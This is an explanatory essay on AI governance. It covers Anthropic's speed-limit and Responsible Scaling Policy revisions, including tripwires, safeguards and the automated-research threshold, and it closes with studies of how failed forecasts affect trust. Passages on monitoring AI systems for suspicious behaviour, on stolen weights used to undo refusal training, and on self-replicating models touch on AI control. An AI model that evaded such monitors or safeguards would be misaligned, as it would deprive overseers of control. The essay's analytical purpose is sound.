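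Amodei's proposed speed limit is much more concrete. He suggested that companies should wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version "as an experiment" and that the wait could grow over time. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as the commentator Michael Parekh noted in *AI* (2026).

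The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The promise covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". For 14 days, Anthropic will not use such a model for research aimed at making future models more capable. An outsider with access to the company's records could check most of this, but Anthropic would presumably decide which models advance the frontier and when training has ended, and some research improves both safety and capabilities. Häggström objected to the length of the wait. He thinks the companies should stop altogether, and he found two weeks so inadequate that he was almost speechless.

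Whether 14 or 60 days is enough depends on how fast AI is forecast to improve itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay keeps growing at the rate these two results imply, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months.

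Those figures are projections, but they show that someone can accept Amodei's value (that safety work should have time to keep up) and still reject his number.

The waiting period would still be reasonable if the fear of runaway self-improvement proved wrong, because a company loses little by keeping a new model out of its research for 60 days if the model wouldn't have sped the research up much. The proposal depends more on the size of the US lead over China. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz summarises him. If it is smaller, Amodei's own premise about authoritarian states would count against slowing down.

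### A plan that lists its assumptions

In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan for preventing severe harm from misuse of AI and from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. They list five assumptions and explain how each affects the plan.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a Google DeepMind paper, assumes that AI will keep advancing through more computing power, more data and better algorithms, without a switch to an entirely different approach, so safeguards can be designed for the kind of AI that exists now. It also assumes that progress won't stop at human level, so developers will need ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily judge. The paper treats the arrival date of powerful AI as uncertain but 2030 or earlier as plausible, and therefore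 favours safeguards that developers could put in place quickly. It adds that AI may speed up AI research, which would leave people less time to react. It also assumes that capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps without a similarly large increase in inputs such as computing power, so developers can find flaws in their methods by testing them on weaker systems first.

Readers who return to the plan in a few years can see which parts to reconsider. If capabilities jump suddenly, experience with weaker systems will be a poor guide, and the part of the plan that relies on it will need to be reconsidered. If powerful AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, very little of the plan needs to change, because it requires only that an early arrival be plausible, and safeguards that developers can apply quickly would also work on a slower schedule.

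The paper gives no probabilities for most of its assumptions, and words like "plausible" and "large" leave room for argument about whether an assumption has failed. It is also a research agenda that doesn't bind Google to delay or withhold a model, and it is easier to be open about assumptions when no product launch depends on them.

### Patterns across the documents

| Document | Value | Forecast | Condition | Action |
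|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Safe, accountable AI | Almost none | System risks "undue harm" | Be able to override it |
| Prime Minister's Office | Human control | Tipping point is near | None | Agree on four guardrails |
| Model Spec | Five values | AI becomes foundational | Instructions conflict | Follow the higher authority |
| Asilomar principle | Caution | None | No consensus on limits | Avoid strong assumptions |
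| Statement on Superintelligence | Safety, public consent | None | Consensus and buy-in | Prohibit until both exist |
| OpenAI Charter | Safety before winning | Only in the trigger | Rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and assist |
| Anthropic's submission | National security | Powerful AI by early 2027 | None | Tests, chip controls, power |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Understanding and control | "Real risk" of acceleration | None | Develop pacing tools |
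| Amodei, Part 2 | Benefits with low risk | Risks can become very small | New frontier model | Wait before using it in research |
| Google DeepMind's plan | Avoiding severe harm | Five listed assumptions | None | Research on safeguards |

Forecasts tend to get vaguer as more people have to agree on them. A single company named a date, over a thousand employees agreed only on "a real risk", and the OECD's member governments predicted almost nothing. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk also had many signatories and gave no date. A cautious joint statement is therefore poor evidence that its signatories hold cautious views, as the comments under the July letter show.

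Most of the proposals would still hold if the accompanying forecasts were wrong, because the forecasts are mainly reasons to act now. The exceptions are proposals that specify quantities, such as 50 gigawatts by 2027 or a wait of 60 to 90 days. These are also the easiest for a government to put into law, so drafters who remove every forecast may end up with principles that nobody can implement.

None of the clauses quoted here gives a probability of catastrophe or an acceptable level of risk. The one explicit probability, the Charter's "better-than-even chance", is the chance that a rival succeeds. The conditions for acting are often vaguer than the actions themselves. OpenAI promised to stop competing and Amodei said Anthropic would stop building, but each company decides for itself whether its conditions have been met.

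## How do if-then commitments work, and what happened when Anthropic tried them?

If-then commitments tie a promised action to a capability that tests can detect. A company that judges for itself whether it has reached its condition for stopping can always conclude that it hasn't, and the commitments' designers hoped to make this harder. Anthropic published the first company safety policy of this kind in September 2023. In February 2026 it gave up the policy's central promise, to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Its reasons show how much that promise had depended on forecasts.

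### Tripwire, test, safeguard, pause

Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment explains one commitment in detail, which addresses the risk that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer sets a tripwire that is triggered if the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

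Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice. It must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A thief could use them to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both must not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

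It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky listed more practical substitutes. Volunteers could do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could play the part of a future AI model over Slack, which would show where novices most need help, and researchers could turn the transcripts into automated questions. The simplest option is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology, and in 2024 most developers relied on simple tests like this. A model that fails an easy quiz probably can't guide anyone through making a weapon, but passing doesn't show that it can.

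Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments was that people can adopt them without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. He also expected the commitments to give test designers a clear target and to help companies plan. That planning, however, requires a company to estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive, so that it can work out how many security staff to hire by then. Anthropic had already reported having to hire much faster to have its next set of safeguards ready in time.

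### The forecast inside a tripwire

Setting the tripwire also requires a forecast, because it has to go off early enough for the developer to finish testing and build the safeguards before the danger arrives. Suppose testing takes 2 months and the safeguards take another 12. The tripwire must then go off 14 months before models reach the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every 4 months, 14 months is 3.5 doublings, so the tripwire must be set at 2^(−3.5), or about 9%, of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 8 months, 14 months is only 1.75 doublings, and the tripwire can be set at about 30%. In general, with a lead time of T and a doubling time of d, the tripwire should be set at 2^(−T/d) of the dangerous level.

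These numbers are illustrative, and real tests rarely measure a dangerous capability on a scale where "twice as much" has a clear meaning. But the numbers show what happens when the developer's forecast is wrong.

| Doubling time the developer expected | Tripwire, as a share of the dangerous level | Actual doubling time | Months from tripwire to danger | Safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
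| 4 months | 1/11 | 4 months | 14 | Just in time |
| 4 months | 1/11 | 8 months | 28 | 14 months early |
| 8 months | 1/3.4 | 8 months | 14 | Just in time |
| 8 months | 1/3.4 | 4 months | 7 | 7 months late |

In the last row, progress is twice as fast as the developer expected. Testing uses 2 of the 7 months, which leaves 5 for a job that takes 12.

The promise to pause is supposed to cover this case. A developer that stops for 7 months loses time and money because of its bad forecast, but it doesn't expose other people to a dangerous, unguarded model, as it would if it continued. The pause therefore lets a developer make a safety commitment without being good at forecasting. However, a longer pause is more tempting to abandon, so a bad enough forecast makes it doubtful that the developer will keep its promise.

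Another complication is that capabilities arrive in steps, one model at a time. Suppose the tripwire is at 1/3.4 of the dangerous level and the latest model is just below the tripwire. If the next model is four times as capable, it will be past the dangerous level the first time anyone tests it.

Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer. Six is about 2.6 doublings, so in the example above a sixfold buffer would give 14 months' warning only if the capability doubled no faster than every 5.4 months or so. (Anthropic's buffer referred to the scaling of its models, which may not translate neatly into danger.)

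In an October 2024 review, about a year after adopting the policy, Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It said its techniques couldn't confidently make the forecasts its tripwires needed, and that it had relied on rough ones instead. It considered the risk minimal because models were improving smoothly at the time, and it removed the sixfold figure from the policy.

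### The policy up to May 2025

Anthropic built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 was the basic set of safeguards, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more about such models. The version in force in early 2025 allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

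The October 2024 review also found minor lapses. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting the model reason step by step. Reporting a three-day delay shows that Anthropic was at least taking its policy seriously, but it responded partly by loosening the rules. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

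Version 2.0 also downgraded a tripwire. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024 it would only prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that the level of this capability it had first considered called for ASL-3. The change may well have been correct, since a company that learns a capability is less dangerous than it thought has good reason to loosen its response. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a tripwire for that reason or because it was about to reach it.

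If-then commitments had their clearest success in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it installed the safeguards as a precaution. It later reported that ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost.

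In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that only a few employees might be able to steal a model, whereas the main biological threat came from many users getting access to an unguarded one. This argument is plausible, but a company that writes its own standard can comply by improving its safeguards or by changing the standard, and Anthropic did some of both in May 2025.

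### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, it assessed whether the policy had achieved what it hoped for in 2023. It had wanted to push its own staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching models, and it thought this had worked. It had also wanted other companies to follow, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and we can't tell how much of this would have happened without it.

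One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In the lead-time example, testing took 2 months. If testing takes longer than the gap between models, the developer is always testing a model it has already surpassed.

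Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly. It had hoped to use evidence from its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made the case weak, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also argued that one company can't achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. Meeting RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would undermine the spirit of the policy.

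The first two reasons are failed forecasts about the world. Anthropic had expected test results to be clear enough to convince other people, and they weren't. It had also hoped that the world would see the dangers by the time models became very capable, and that governments would then help coordinate safeguards. That hadn't happened by February 2026. By contrast, Anthropic says it had already recognised in 2023 that some of the strictest safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It made the promise anyway because it expected help.

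None of these failures concerned how quickly AI would improve, so the advantage Karnofsky claimed for if-then commitments partly holds. People could adopt the policy without agreeing on when dangerous AI would arrive, but they still had to be able to recognise it when it did and then act together.

The new policy also rests on a forecast. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise because of something it expected its rivals to do. Anthropic also judged that it would be worse for a careful company to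 fall behind than to keep racing, and many of its critics disagree.

### What replaced the pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious research on security and systematic checks of how its models behave. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to argue strongly that no malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

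Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not as hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A company can meet goals like these just by doing the work. Anthropic also aims to find more ways round its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Meeting that goal would be more informative, because the company could try hard and still fail.

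Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report that estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. The policy requires outside review when the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can request a review in other cases, though that review may be private.

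Outsiders have already used these reports to challenge Anthropic. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the first report's section on automated research and judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used a model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and by November that concern looked justified.

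An appendix still contains a promise to delay, but under narrower conditions. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (one that passes the automated-research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but the promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match those arguments and delay until it does.

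Both promises depend on what rivals are secretly doing and will do next, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether the promises apply. Neither applies when rivals press ahead with weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the rewrite. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

The other two leading developers set their triggers differently, according to Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. OpenAI scored its models low, medium, high or critical on four types of risk. It could not deploy a model that still scored "high" with safeguards in place, and had to stop developing one that still scored "critical". Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" and planned tests to give early warning of them, but decided case by case which safeguards each level required. If a model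 reached a warning level too early, Google could pause or add other protocols, such as more precise tests.

Anthropic started out close to OpenAI's approach and has moved towards Google's. It now says that listing specific safeguards for future models is "overly rigid", and that developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets developers adapt as they learn, but an auditor can check whether a company has installed a classifier much more easily than whether its argument is strong.

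### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, treats the promise to pause as the only commitment that had really bound the company. It points out that after dropping the promise, Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building. The sequence shows that Anthropic dropped the promise just as keeping it was becoming more expensive, though it doesn't prove that money was the motive.

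*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, defends the decision. It expects some readers to be upset, but argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

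Anthropic would have broken its old promise if it had deployed or kept training a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. The available evidence doesn't show that it did. It withdrew the promise before reaching the higher levels, where keeping it would have been hardest. Withdrawing the promise wasn't the same as breaking it, but Anthropic released itself, and the people who had relied on the promise, such as employees who joined because of it or politicians who thought regulation could wait, had no say.

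The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gave the change a qualified defence in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It writes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. Its argument for the change is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway. But a company that expects to break a promise is partly predicting its own choices, which the promise is supposed to constrain.

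Some people who want a halt to frontier AI development complain instead that conditional pledges delayed stronger demands. From 2023 a company could tell a worried legislator that it already had a plan to stop if things became dangerous, and the legislator could reasonably decide to wait. When the company later withdrew the plan, that time had been lost. Defenders of the pledges reply that they were a trial run for regulation. Karnofsky presented them that way, and the Californian, New York and European rules on safety frameworks fit that account. However, Anthropic describes those rules as transparency requirements, and a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to stop, so both sides can cite the rules as evidence. Nobody knows whether governments would have passed anything stronger if companies had promised nothing.

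### A threshold met by expectation

The biggest test of the new policy so far came in November 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic reaches its automated-research threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. For this second condition, automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

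"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. At twice the rate, it would be 81-fold.

Anthropic had already revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

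In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

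METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already passed its threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates, so "not yet by a factor of 2" gave the public very little information about how close Anthropic was.

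METR published a broader assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

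The public can't check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording of Anthropic's stock market prospectus changed. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. In an amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of improvement, not on what its current models had shown. On 9 November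 it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

It makes sense to count expectations because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. A company that waits to observe a doubling will act late, like the developer whose safeguards were ready 7 months after the danger arose. But counting expectations makes the tripwire a forecast, which outsiders can't verify. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR also listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish. If-then commitments were attractive because people wouldn't have to agree on a forecast, but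 three years later Anthropic's most consequential "if" depended on a forecast it hadn't published.

The threshold may also give warning too late. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. In the threefold example, if computing power still grows threefold, an 81-fold improvement requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three times the usual rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

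Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they have to work four to nine times as fast to produce a two- to threefold improvement. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the required speed-up to about ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a similar figure, about twelve. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it relies on a very simple model of research. But if it is even roughly right, a company that waits for progress to double will already have researchers working at many times their former speed. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

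Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, four days before the company said so on different grounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, less than a year away. If progress keeps accelerating, the lead-time calculation gets harder, because the doubling time shrinks while the developer is still building its safeguards. Better tests may not solve this problem. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

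One way to judge what the 2026 rewrite changed is to ask what the earlier policy would now require of Anthropic. In March 2025, the policy set a threshold for AI that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the scaling of AI, and it required specific safeguards before Anthropic could deploy a model that passed the threshold. Anthropic's November announcement wouldn't have triggered this requirement immediately, since it was about future models and the definitions have changed. But if those models turn out as Anthropic expects, the old rules would probably have made it choose between stronger safeguards and a pause.

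Under the current rules, Anthropic must keep working on its security and monitoring plans, publish reports, and in some cases submit them to outside review. It must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor that will have one can make a strong case for its safety. The first condition would be hard to show, since OpenAI had announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". In November Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the 14-day wait or the postponed training run that it accepted that autumn.

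## Does a forecast that proves wrong cost the forecaster trust?

An organisation that publishes forecasts risks its credibility, which is how knowledgeable and honest its audience thinks it is. Psychologists have measured this risk in experiments, mostly using hypothetical scenarios about volcanoes, stocks and vaccines. Forecasters lose credibility when events go against their forecasts, but how much depends on how they worded the forecast and how much doubt they admitted beforehand.

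### When the unlikely happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people recruited online about an erupting volcano. Some read a volcanologist's forecast that the lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 km, and others read that it had a "20% likelihood" of doing so. Two more groups read both phrases together, each in a different order. Everyone rated how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed and how far they trusted the information to be complete and unbiased. Then they learned that the lava had gone past 3.5 km, and rated the volcanologist again.

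The volcanologist lost credibility in all four groups, most with the word alone and least with the number alone. The wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much credibility was lost (a partial eta squared of .08), usually considered a medium-sized effect. The volcanologist lost significantly more credibility with "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the same number alone. Before people knew the outcome, the wording had made no reliable difference to their ratings.

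In a second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire, and some saw the range "10–30% likelihood". The forecaster again lost the most credibility by saying "unlikely" (partial eta squared .09), and using the range reduced the loss no more than using "20%" did. A third experiment with 246 people compared "20%" with a narrow range of 15–25% and a wide one of 10–30%, and found no significant difference in lost credibility. Jenkins and colleagues had expected ranges to do better because they admit more uncertainty.

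The ratings also didn't carry over into what people said they would do. The forecast's format had no overall effect on whether they would evacuate a city the next time or how much they would pay for home insurance. After the flood or fire, people said they would pay more for insurance whichever forecast they had read. A forecaster can therefore lose credibility in a survey without people ignoring the next warning.

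A listener can reasonably lose some trust in the volcanologist after the lava arrives, even though the outcome doesn't prove the volcanologist wrong. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the volcanologist is well calibrated, and a 50% chance that the events this person calls 20% likely happen half the time. When the lava arrives, the odds that the volcanologist is well calibrated become 0.2 to 0.5, so the listener's confidence should fall from 50% to 29%. If the lava had stopped short, that confidence should have risen to 62%. A single outcome is therefore some evidence about a forecaster, especially one the listener doesn't know.

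### What people think the forecaster advised

Jenkins and colleagues studied only forecasts that pointed the wrong way. Two later experiments with 859 Canadians and Americans, 258 in the first and 601 in the second, also included forecasts that pointed the right way. Participants imagined consulting a financial adviser, who said that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave the probability as a percentage (20% or 70% in the first experiment, 25% or 75% in the second). They imagined buying the stock if the probability was high and not buying it if the probability was low. They then learned whether the stock had gone up or down.

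The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Forecast | Outcome | More credible adviser | Cohen's d in the two experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of a rise | Stock rose | The one who gave a number | 0.96 and 0.80 |
| Low probability of a rise | Stock fell | The one who said "unlikely" | 0.80 and 0.46 |
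| High probability of a rise | Rose or fell | Neither | No significant difference |

The advantage of numbers over words therefore held when low-probability forecasts looked wrong, but reversed when the forecasts looked right. In the first experiment, an adviser whose 20% forecasts were well calibrated would see the stock fall four times out of five. If the two effects are weighted by those odds, saying "unlikely" rather than "20%" would raise the adviser's credibility by about 0.45 standard deviations on average. In the second experiment the gain would be about 0.15. This rough calculation suggests that an adviser who wants to be trusted could do better with the vaguer word. "Unlikely" is vague enough that participants asked what percentage best captured it gave an average of 48%.

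People probably heard the forecast as advice. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like "don't buy", whereas "a 20% chance of rising" could be read either way. In the second experiment, participants rated verbal forecasts as conveying a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and numerical forecasts as doing the opposite. Their ratings of the adviser depended much more on whether the implied recommendation had worked out than on how close the stated probability was to the outcome. Once the researchers accounted for the recommendation, the forecast's numerical accuracy had practically no further effect on credibility.

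This matters for policy documents because readers may judge a forecast by the advice they find in it. Like Aesop's shepherd boy, a group that asks for costly precautions against a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe will usually seem to have raised a false alarm, even if the cost-loss rule justified its advice. Leaving out the advice may not help, since the financial adviser gave none and people inferred it anyway. It seems better to give the probability as a number and state the advice separately, with the threshold that justifies it. But the experiments didn't test whether readers would then judge the forecast separately from the advice.

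### Admitting doubt before the bad news

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial run in November 2020 with 328 British adults. Half read a confident announcement by a government representative that a new Covid vaccine was 60% effective and that the government "will be able to" lift restrictions. The others read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that the government "may be able to" lift restrictions. The two groups trusted the representative equally. Both then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine's effectiveness was nearer 40%.

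Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further after the confident announcement (d = 0.34). A randomly chosen reader of the confident version would have lost more trust than a randomly chosen reader of the cautious one about 60% of the time. The total loss, estimated roughly from the published statistics, was about 0.93 standard deviations of people's changes in trust after the confident announcement and 0.58 after the cautious one. The caveats therefore prevented a little over a third of the loss.

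That is a worthwhile benefit, and the cautious forecast was wrong too, since 40% is outside its range of 50% to 70%. But the trial can't show which part of the cautious announcement helped, because the announcement combined a range, a reason for the range, and less confident promises about infections and restrictions. The promises are particularly relevant to policy documents, because the confident representative predicted both the vaccine's effectiveness and what the government would be able to do as a result.

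A larger experiment, reported in Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns's *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, isolated the effect of giving a range. It showed 2,165 British adults the same estimates of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a confidence interval. The interval did not significantly reduce belief in the estimates or willingness to take the vaccine. When later data turned out worse than the estimate but just inside the interval, people who had seen the interval reacted less negatively than those who had not. However, the study measured confidence in the vaccine, not trust in whoever had made the estimate.

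Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, measured trust in the source. Their 800 participants, mostly young and educated, read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and later learned that new data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. In an interview for Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Charlotte Dries called the setup "very artificial" and said she couldn't conclude from it that more openness would have prevented the loss of trust during the real pandemic.

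Communicators may still gain in the short term by hiding their doubts. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on Covid science with more than 6,000 Americans. Downplaying uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies at first, but later reversals in the projections could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. An organisation that needs a law passed this year may accept that risk, particularly if its leadership will have changed by the time the forecast fails.

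### Which admissions cost trust?

On average, admitting doubt doesn't seem to make people distrust the source immediately, which might have outweighed the later protection. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, with 23 of the studies showing no significant effect individually. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators, though, and their control groups differed. Some read a confident claim, while others read a claim that just didn't mention uncertainty.

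The average also combines kinds of doubt that have different effects. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, a review of 43 articles, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly reduced it (d = −0.12). AI forecasts involve both kinds of doubt. A document that reports how far apart sceptics and concerned experts are may therefore lose a little credibility, but effects this small are a weak reason to leave the disagreement out.

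Vague statements of uncertainty seem to reduce trust more than numerical ones. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports a study of over 10,000 people in 12 countries. In that study, giving a numerical range slightly reduced trust in Covid statistics but not in their source, while saying only that the true number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

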